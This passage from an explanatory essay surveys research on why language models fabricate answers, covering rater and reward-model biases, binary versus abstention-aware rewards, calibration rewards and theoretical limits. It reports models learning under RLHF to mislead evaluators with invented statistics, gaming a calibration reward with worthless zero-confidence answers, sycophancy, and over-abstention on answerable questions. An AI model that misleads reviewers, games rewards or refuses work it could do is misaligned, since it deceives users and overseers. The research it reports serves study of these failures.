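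Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) address abstention more directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did.

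An assistant trained on those scores would do better to make something up than to refuse. But the fault in question was refusing a *reasonable* request, and the annotators' instructions allowed refusing an impossible one. Summarizing an article included in the prompt is a reasonable request. A demand for a birthday the model has never seen is arguably impossible, and the study doesn't show how raters would have scored an abstention there.

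Hosking and colleagues next tested the effect of tone by giving the models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, looked for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. Excluding refusals, the crowdworkers found errors in 7.1% of the cautious texts and 2.2% of the authoritative ones, while the researchers found them in 12.5% and 24.6%. The crowdworkers therefore judged the authoritative texts to be more accurate, although they were probably less accurate.

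The researchers' own figures are rough. Three hundred texts across five versions of the instructions is about 60 each, so each rate is based on perhaps 15 errors or fewer, and the researchers were not blind to their hypothesis. But the gap for assertive texts is so wide that chance probably doesn't explain all of it. In the earlier calculation, an error that raters don't notice scores as correct, which lowers the implied threshold for answering.

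Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and its quality score. They say they can't tell which causes which, since a good answer may seem assertive because it is good.

Both of those studies concern how an answer sounds, whereas *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether raters reward agreement. Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a mistake. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from those features, in effect a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are sums of feature weights. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit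 it, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. The link to fabrication is loose, because a sycophantic answer usually repeats a falsehood from the user, while an invented birthday comes from the model.

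Later work makes the bias look smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf along with two other preference datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect differed between datasets, and the largest margins often came where agreeing was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery was therefore a preference for agreeing with users who were right. Studies of hedging also need to record which hedges were warranted, because counting hedges in chosen and rejected answers can't distinguish a dislike of needless hedging from a dislike of honest doubt.

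### Scoring the same answer twice

A reward model can be more biased than the people it learned from. Zhou and colleagues tested one from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, that had learned from the same four datasets. It scored replies to questions about capital cities, written using 30 common phrasings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point difference between plain statements and weakeners corresponds to a prediction that raters would choose the plain reply 99.7% of the time, but the annotators' actual preference was much weaker.

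Part of the excess may come from the test itself. Short replies about capitals are not much like the summaries and long answers in the training data, and a reward model's scores can be erratic on unfamiliar text. This should still concern developers, because reinforcement learning trains the model on those scores even when they are erratic.

Leng and colleagues compared answers that differed only in their stated confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10. They made two copies of the same answer and appended a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. One answer on how to detail a car, for instance, ended with "Confidence: 2".

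All the reward models the researchers tested tended to favor the high-confidence copy of an answer, to varying degrees, whether the answer was the better or the worse one. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the models picked the worse answer far more often than they had without any scores. Removing the instruction that explained the scale reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

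This result could explain why fabrications sound confident, which binary grading does not explain. A reward model with this bias gives higher scores to answers that sound certain, even when they are wrong.

The source of the bias is less clear. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain neither requests for a confidence score nor answers that include one, so raters can't have taught the preference directly. The instruction also asked for confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the answer, and a reward model might treat a 2 out of 10 as a bad review. The researchers got a reward model to favour low confidence on the worse answers by training it further on examples that paired good answers with high confidence scores and bad answers with low ones. The test included only texts that answered the question, so a reward model that marks down "Confidence: 2" might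 still score "I don't know" above a bad guess.

Tulu-2-DPO-7B, one of the models in the test, showed the same bias. It is a chatbot trained with direct preference optimization, so its own probabilities imply a score for each answer. This result matters because some developers now use AI-generated judgments in place of human ones, as Sharma and colleagues mention. Replacing the human rater with an AI doesn't change the Bradley-Terry calculation, and an AI judge that learned from human preferences may have the same biases as the human raters.

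### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A biased reward is a problem only if training exploits it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens by showing people a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

In their reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), picked one of two answers to a question, and argued for it. The researchers trained this model, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2-7B, against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For a programming task, the researchers first watched how people checked code. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing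 the two easiest tests of each problem.

They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, for the reading task, and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. These evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for being right. They did not know which version of the model had produced what they saw. The researchers counted how often they approved an output, and how often they approved a *wrong* one on questions where both versions had failed:

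| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. Evaluators used their full three minutes on both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain their higher error rates. The increase also wasn't limited to a few gullible people. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading set-ups and for 90% in programming, although the programming result is statistically weak (p = 0.049) because there were only ten programmers.

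Fabrication is part of the explanation for the reading task. Both versions invented evidence for their answers, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found the later version's more convincing. In one case, the trained model defended its answer about open-access journals with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also contradicted itself less often, so evaluators lost another clue they had been using.

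In a further run, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. The model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less. This indicates that the problem came from rewarding what a hurried person would accept, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Training made the model's fabrications more persuasive, but the model was already fabricating beforehand, so training didn't start the behavior. The task also forced the model to choose an answer and defend it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether approval-based rewards make models stop saying "I don't know". The evaluators also had little time. Wen and colleagues accept that more or less capable evaluators might give different results, and they suggest that richer feedback than a verdict of right or wrong could hold up better. But they also point out that much crowdsourced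 feedback comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend a minute on a comparison, which is less than their own evaluators had.

### What developers ask raters to reward

These biases depend partly on what raters are told to do. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who gave overall scores to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with each reply as a user. These instructions more or less invite raters to mark down a reply that doesn't answer the question. A developer could instead tell raters to follow OpenAI's guidelines, which rank an abstention above a wrong answer.

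Suppose raters had the time and sources to follow that instruction, and chose "I don't know" over a wrong date in 95 of 100 comparisons and a correct date over "I don't know" in 75 of 100. The implied threshold would rise from 28% in the earlier example to about 73%. Training with a reward model could then teach the assistant to abstain, but only if the reward model can distinguish correct dates from wrong ones. That condition is hard to meet for obscure birthdays, where the reward model may have no more information than the assistant it is scoring.

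Asking about a fault directly also changes what people report. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, had 193 adults without professional AI experience try to provoke hallucinations in chatbots and then fill in a ten-item questionnaire. On a scale from −1 to +1, they rated factual accuracy 0.34 but non-deceptive presentation only 0.09. Nobody checked whether the chatbots' answers were true, so the scores measure impressions. Still, the participants marked the chatbots down for misleading presentation when asked about it directly, which raters who only pick the better of two answers never are.

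Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model, the preference model that Anthropic had used in training its commercial assistant Claude 2. They used it to pick the best of many sampled answers, then repeated the test after adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful responses. It picked more truthful answers the second time. The model could evidently distinguish true answers from pleasing ones, but its ordinary scores gave that distinction too little weight.

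The Claude 2 test is unusual because it used a company's own reward model. Most of the other evidence comes from public datasets and open reward models, and a laboratory's private comparisons may differ in almost every respect, including who the raters are, what they can look up and whether any of the answers they compare is an abstention. A company might pay experts to check facts, or it might collect quick thumbs-up votes from customers who dislike being told that the assistant doesn't know. *From Preference Data to Personalization* concludes that the pressure can run towards or away from agreement, depending on the content, whether the user's claim is valid and how the annotation is set up. I expect the pressure for or against hedging to depend on at least as many factors.

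A biased reward may also contribute less to sycophancy than it appears to. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on open models at successive stages of training. Much of the sycophancy was present after pretraining and fine-tuning, and preference training often added little or nothing on most of the benchmarks. In two of the three model families, the preference datasets were about as sycophantic on average as the fine-tuning datasets, but there was far more fine-tuning data, and the four most sycophantic datasets were all fine-tuning sets. Developers may therefore be more responsible for sycophancy, through their choice of fine-tuning data, than raters are.

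Expressed doubt seems to follow a different pattern, at least in the older models that Zhou and colleagues compared. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the fine-tuned text-davinci-002 both used more weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) than strengtheners (expressions of certainty). Text-davinci-003, which had also gone through RLHF, used more strengtheners than weakeners.

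## Experiments that change the reward

OpenAI may have changed several things between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the reward. Since 2024, researchers have run several experiments that come close to the cleaner test, in which copies of one model are trained with different rewards but otherwise identically. Most of the models they trained have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by commercial standards.

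### One question, eight answers

Several of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each sampled answer with the rest of its group. To calculate an answer's advantage, the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

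Suppose a model answers a question about a birthday eight times. Two answers are correct, five are wrong, and one is "I don't know". Under binary grading, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Under a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, the average is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.86.

| Answer | Advantage, binary grading | Advantage, ternary reward |
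|---|---|---|
| Correct (2) | +1.73 | +1.60 |
| "I don't know" (1) | −0.58 | +0.44 |
| Wrong (5) | −0.58 | −0.73 |

Binary grading gives the abstention the same negative advantage as a wrong date. Scoring both as −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, because the normalization cancels any shift or stretch of the scale. The ternary reward gives the abstention a positive advantage here, but only because the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, which puts the average reward below the abstention's zero. With five correct answers and two wrong ones, the abstention's advantage would be −0.44.

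If all the answers are wrong except for the one abstention, binary grading gives every answer a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the ternary reward, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65. Binary grading therefore directly discourages abstention only on questions the model *sometimes* gets right. For binary grading to make a model invent a birthday that it never gets right, the habit of guessing has to spread from those questions.

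### Abstention after ordinary correctness training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether it spreads. They trained four open models (three from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0, so an abstention again earned the same as an error, though the training algorithm was older than GRPO. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

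They then gave the models questions that have no answer. One set held 600 word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, and another held 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. For a third set, OpenAI's o3-mini had made competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The altered version omits "starting with 1", so many solutions fit. A model with ordinary correctness training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

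Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, eleven of the twelve refusal rates were below 10%. The models were trained only on mathematics, yet refusals also fell on the factual questions, so the habit of answering carried over to another subject.

Shi and colleagues compared the model before and after training, but they did not train a copy on the same problems under a different reward. Training on forty thousand problems that all have answers might teach a model to expect an answer whatever the reward. As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the problems with damaged ones and rewarded refusal on those. Refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 8% to 85% on the word problems and from 9% to 99% on the factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on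 GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57% to 50% on problems from a harder competition. Because the remedy changes both the data and the reward, it can't separate their effects either.

A model that had simply learned to refuse every factual question would have got the same 99%, because all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical. Under the remedy, abstaining on a solvable problem still earns 0, even when the model can't solve it. The question about Kalai's birthday is such a case, because it has an answer that the model lacks.

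### The same model under two rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, came closer to the ideal experiment. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and changed only the reward. One copy got +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, abstention included. The other got the ternary reward. They tested both copies on CRAG and on three sets of questions absent from the training: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require a model to combine several facts. These are the averages over the four sets when the models had no documents to consult:

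| Model | Further training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention in both models. Correct answers increased slightly, while wrong answers rose by roughly ten percentage points. When the models could consult retrieved documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 47.7% under the binary reward because it found the right answer much more often, but its abstentions still dropped to almost nothing. A binary reward can therefore reduce errors even when it nearly eliminates abstention.

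The ternary reward made the model abstain selectively rather than at random. Llama trained with it was right on about 60% of the questions it answered, while the copy trained with the binary reward answered everything and was right on 37%. On the hardest CRAG questions, with documents available, the binary copy was wrong nearly 100% of the time, while the ternary copy abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the remaining 15.5%. The ternary reward also reduced the number of correct answers, most of all for Qwen without documents, which gave over a third fewer than its binary copy.

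Wei and colleagues also varied the value of an abstention, which amounts to moving the confidence threshold. Adding the binary copy gives four settings for the same model (Llama with documents, tested on CRAG):

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold it implies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
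| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

This is the best evidence that the choice of reward can raise or lower fabrication. With the model and questions held fixed, wrong answers fall each time the reward for abstaining rises. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* likewise concludes, from tests on several models and datasets, that adjusting this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

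The answers that disappear from one row to the next also give a rough check on the threshold formula. When the reward rose from 0 to +0.5, the model lost 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the answers it gave up were right. This fits the formula's predicted range of 50% to 75%. The step from −1 to −0.5 also fits, at 17% against a predicted range of 0 to 25%. The step from −0.5 to 0 doesn't fit, at about 13% against a predicted range of 25% to 50%. This is decent agreement for a model that has to estimate its own chances of being right, but the figures have no error ranges, and training also changes what the model gets right.

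The same experiment limits how much of the problem a binary reward can explain. Llama without documents was already wrong on 53.1% of questions before this training, and the binary reward raised that to 63.3%. Fine-tuning on reference answers, which involves no reward, raised it to 75.2% and eliminated abstention just as thoroughly. Some of the original 53.1% may come from rewards that Meta used when post-training Llama, but an experiment that starts from Meta's finished model can't measure how much.

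Later papers often treat the effect of binary rewards as settled. *KARL* (2026) says that standard verifiable rewards tend to make models more confident and less likely to abstain, and *TIAR* (2026) says that they encourage guessing. Both statements come from surveys of earlier work, so they aren't new evidence.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Rewarding abstention doesn't directly make a model sound less sure of the answers it does give. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model state a confidence with every answer and reward it for getting the confidence right. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

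c − (q − c)²

A model that says "7 March" with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if the date is right and 0 − 0.64 = −0.64 if it is wrong. Suppose its real chance of being right is p. A little algebra turns the expected reward into

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its real chance of being right and negative otherwise. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average and stating 100% scores 0.20. The first term grows with p, so the model still scores highest by giving its most likely answer. For a birthday it has no information about, a guess stated with full confidence loses about 0.99 points on average, while the same guess stated with its real 0.27% chance of being right loses nothing.

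In the main experiment, the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table gives accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA, and their averages across six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten bands by confidence.

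| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA, because the model's accuracy rose while its confidence stayed the same. On the other six datasets, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse. The model gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, and on HotpotQA its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

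To make the comparison fairer, Damani and colleagues gave this copy, which had not been trained to state a confidence, the same instructions to reason about its uncertainty. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the difference comes from the reward rather than the prompt. Repeating the training on another developer's model, OLMo-2-7B, gave a similar result, with an error of 0.38 under the correctness reward and 0.09 under the combined one. The benefit was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B (0.36 and 0.23).

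The model trained with the combined reward still answered every question and was wrong about as often, on about 38% of HotpotQA against 37% for the copy that learned from correctness alone. The combined reward did change how the model expressed doubt. An answer like "7 March, confidence 2%" may still give an invented date, but it isn't a confident fabrication as long as the user sees the number. A developer could also have the software withhold answers below a chosen confidence.

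Models can game rewards for confidence. If the reward scores only calibration, the best strategy is to give a worthless answer with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and it did that, with a calibration error of 0 and an accuracy of 0.

Keeping the correctness term doesn't always prevent this. If the logarithmic loss from pretraining replaces the squared error, a model with a 20% chance of being right would average about −0.30 for an honest attempt but score 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The squared error avoids the problem because it never exceeds 1, the bonus for a correct answer. In a toy task that asked for the next draw from a lottery with five outcomes, a model trained with the logarithmic loss gave an invalid answer almost every time, while one trained with the squared error was right 34.4% of the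 time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of gaming the reward, so models don't always learn to exploit the loophole.

Both of these rewards need an answer key. Leng and colleagues, whose tests showed reward models favouring confident copies of the same answer, looked for a correction that works with preference data alone. They tried two. The first was to train the assistant against the reward model they had corrected. The second leaves the reward model as it is and removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer. It then compares the score with a running average of recent scores and adjusts it by

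2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 2 ends up with a reward of 2.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.4 if it stated 20%. An answer that scores 0 ends up with −0.8 at 90% and +0.6 at 20%. Stating high confidence now increases the reward only when the reward model scores the answer above average.

They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with each method and with ordinary RLHF. When Llama answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, both methods gave a lower calibration error than ordinary RLHF on all six test sets. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the error was 0.17 after ordinary RLHF, 0.12 with the corrected reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted score. Accuracy and scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, stayed about the same.

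The results give less support to Leng and colleagues' claim that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse. It did push stated confidence towards the top of the scale, but in these direct answers, Llama's calibration error fell on four of the six datasets because accuracy rose. Mistral's calibration error rose slightly on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and the science questions of SciQ.

Some of the improvement may also come from a general drop in stated confidence. On SciQ, the adjusted score halved Llama's calibration error but made its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, Llama still reported roughly 90% confidence under the adjusted score, although a model that skips the working gets only about one problem in ten right.

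### When a model abstains too much

Rewarding abstention may produce too much of it. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the copy of Qwen trained with the ternary reward abstained on about 91% of the questions when it had no documents. It answered 3.6% correctly, compared with 7.9% for the original model. With a 50% confidence threshold for answering, most of this abstention is sensible, since even the copy trained with the binary reward was right only 13.2% of the time. But a user willing to check doubtful answers loses some correct ones.

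The choice of grader can make the results much worse. In most of their runs, Wei and colleagues used another language model to grade answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model answered fewer than 4% of the CRAG questions and got all of those wrong. The threshold formula suggests why. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, but the checker accepts only half of its right answers because the rest are worded differently from the answer key. The checker then marks only 35% of the model's answers correct, which is below the threshold, so the model learns to decline questions it would usually answer correctly.

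Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action* that collapse can happen even with a perfect grader. Suppose the penalty is 4.5 points per error, which sets the threshold for answering at about 82%. A model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 50% of the time on the other half. Answering gains an average of 0.45 points per question on the easy half and loses 1.75 on the hard half, so the best policy is to answer only the easy half.

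However, training changes the model gradually. If the model's tendency to answer is largely shared across questions, the larger losses on the hard half reduce it on the easy half too. Once the model abstains on nearly every question, it recovers very slowly, because it rarely samples an answer and so rarely receives the reward for answering an easy question. The penalty for moving away from the starting model, which should push it back toward answering, also weakens. Both effects are proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time.

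Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.65, the score for answering everything, towards zero. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty a developer chooses for wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone correct answer would get +2.65. Once answers are rare, the size of the penalty therefore has no effect, and a model that should answer only when it is more than 82% confident would learn to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident.

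When Che and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters this way, it stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but later recovered. The proofs assume a simplified link between the questions and the decision to answer, and Che and colleagues state that their theorem for whole texts does not cover ordinary transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. The experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that collapse is not inevitable. Without documents, Llama would have lost points by answering every CRAG question, yet the copy trained with the ternary reward still answered 55% of them.

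Che and colleagues propose a fix similar to the method of Damani and colleagues. During training, the model answers every question and states its confidence, so it can't learn to abstain on everything. The software applies the confidence threshold only after training. Damani and colleagues raise the related concern that a model that has learned to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them.

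Another approach is to reward abstaining more on questions the model finds harder. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for search agents, which are models that look things up before they answer. The trainer first estimates how often the model gets each question right, then rewards an abstention with roughly one minus that estimate. A penalty reduces the reward if the model starts to collapse. The weak point may be the estimate, which is made before this training. Wei and colleagues tried extra rewards based on a similar advance check of what the model knew. These helped the binary reward somewhat but did nothing for the ternary one. Wei and colleagues attribute that failure to the model's knowledge changing during training.

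Supervised fine-tuning can cause over-abstention too. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to answer "I don't know" to the training questions it had not solved in any of 256 attempts. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K problems, although the original model solved 83% of them.

### New topics, longer answers and larger models

The ternary copy transferred better. Although trained only on factual questions, it solved 84.6% of GSM8K's math problems, got 12.7% wrong and abstained on 2.7%, so it had evidently learned something more specific than a general reluctance to answer. Stated confidence transfers less well. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model's calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.21 on other kinds, where it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

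Training can also damage other skills. One copy was trained first to imitate examples of reasoning about uncertainty and then on mathematics. On non-mathematical questions, it often worked out the right answer but put a random number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised its accuracy on other subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

These experiments measured fabrication in short answers, where a grader can mark the whole reply right, wrong or abstaining. That scheme doesn't suit a 20-sentence biography. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being true, the whole biography is free of errors only 36% of the time. A reward that treats any false sentence as a wrong answer would teach the model to refuse to write biographies, and one that overlooks a few false sentences would let some invented birthdays go unpenalised. It would be more useful for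 the model to leave out or flag only the doubtful date, and to teach that, the reward has to score each claim separately.

The ternary reward also reduced wrong answers in larger models, but by less. On CRAG with documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% for Llama3.1-8B, but only from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, which made fewer errors to begin with. For Llama3.3-70B, wrong answers over the four question sets fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 51%.

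These experiments don't show how much of a commercial chatbot's fabrication comes from its reward, because an experiment with one reward on one set of questions can't reproduce a company's mixture of verifiable rewards, preference data and fine-tuning. The company could find out by training two copies of its model, changing only the reward for abstaining.

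## Causes other than the reward

Until a company publishes such a comparison, the reward is one explanation among several. The birthday may have been missing from the training text, or it may be a question no program can answer. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to state facts it never learned, or a familiar name may have triggered an answer. Some of these explain only why a model doesn't know a birthday. An alternative to the reward must also explain why the model names a date instead of abstaining.

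### Facts that appear only once

The singleton bound predicts that a pretrained model will produce more falsehoods when more of the facts in its training text appear only once. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested this by controlling how often each fact appeared.

The first experiments used very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training set had thousands of lines from the film database IMDb, giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The sets ranged from mostly repeated lines to nearly all unique ones. The trained models then generated new lines. As the share of facts that appeared once in the training set rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lines that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

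*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites these simulations as showing that novelty in the training set drives hallucination as the theory predicts. It is right about the direction of the effect, but Miao and Kearns found that the size varied a lot with the model and the data, and they use the formula only as a guide. Part of the trend also has a simpler explanation. A sample of fixed size with fewer singletons tends to contain fewer different facts, so a simple model has fewer names and titles to mix up.

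The researchers then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models learned faster and stated fewer falsehoods when fewer facts appeared only once. The training used only the next-word loss, so no reward favored answering. Rewards are therefore not necessary for fabrication. But the biographies contained no abstentions for the models to imitate, so the experiment can't show how a model that had learned to abstain would handle the same gaps in its knowledge.

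Miao and Kearns also found a way to reduce falsehoods without filling those gaps. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training, the hallucination rate of the smallest T5 model fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on prompts for a particular fact stayed about the same. But late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples early in training worked better for these models, reducing hallucination by 8–10%.

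The T5 result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test let the model choose whom to write about. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 biographies wrong. If the repetition makes it write 40 of the 100 about people whose details it has memorized, and it still gets half of the other 60 wrong, its errors fall from 50 to 30, a 40% reduction, even though it has learned nothing about anyone else. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might become more likely to bring up the repeated facts. That wouldn't help a user who asks for Kalai's birthday, because the user has already chosen the subject.

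### A proof about models that always answer

Some ignorance would remain even if the training text contained every fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue from the theory of computation that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. Müller and colleagues conclude that, if the proof is correct, developers should aim to manage hallucination rather than eliminate it.

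The proof uses a technique called diagonalization. It starts with a numbered list of every language model at every stage of its training, and another of every possible question. The "correct" answer to question 0 is defined as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on. A program could compute these correct answers, yet every model on the list gets at least one of them wrong. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number. Model 20, for example, is then wrong on question 20 and on the infinitely many questions after it.

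In their proof, Xu and colleagues define the correct answers after the models have given theirs, so that each model gets some wrong. A calculator that returns 55 for 17 + 38 also "hallucinates" in this sense, because one can define a world in which the correct answer is 56. They acknowledge that a model that answers some unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world", but the proof doesn't show that this world is the real one.

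A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still make errors very rarely. If users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before, the errors that model 20 is guaranteed to make affect only about one question in a million. The title of a reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), makes the same distinction.

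The larger gap is abstention, because the formal definition counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model can refuse any number of questions, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds a result about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish running. No program can solve this for every case, so a model that always answers must be wrong infinitely often. But the only outputs in the theorem are yes and no. If a model could also output "I can't tell", it could answer the cases it can prove and decline the rest.

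Some of the limits matter in practice. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. At 20 letters there are more than a million strings, and each extra letter doubles the number. A model that claims to have given the full list after a page of output is wrong, and a larger model would still fail at some greater length. Recalling a birthday involves no such calculation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computing power, and that the main theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources such as a database.

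Like missing text, then, the limits of computation explain why a model lacks an answer, and they leave open why it gives one anyway.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

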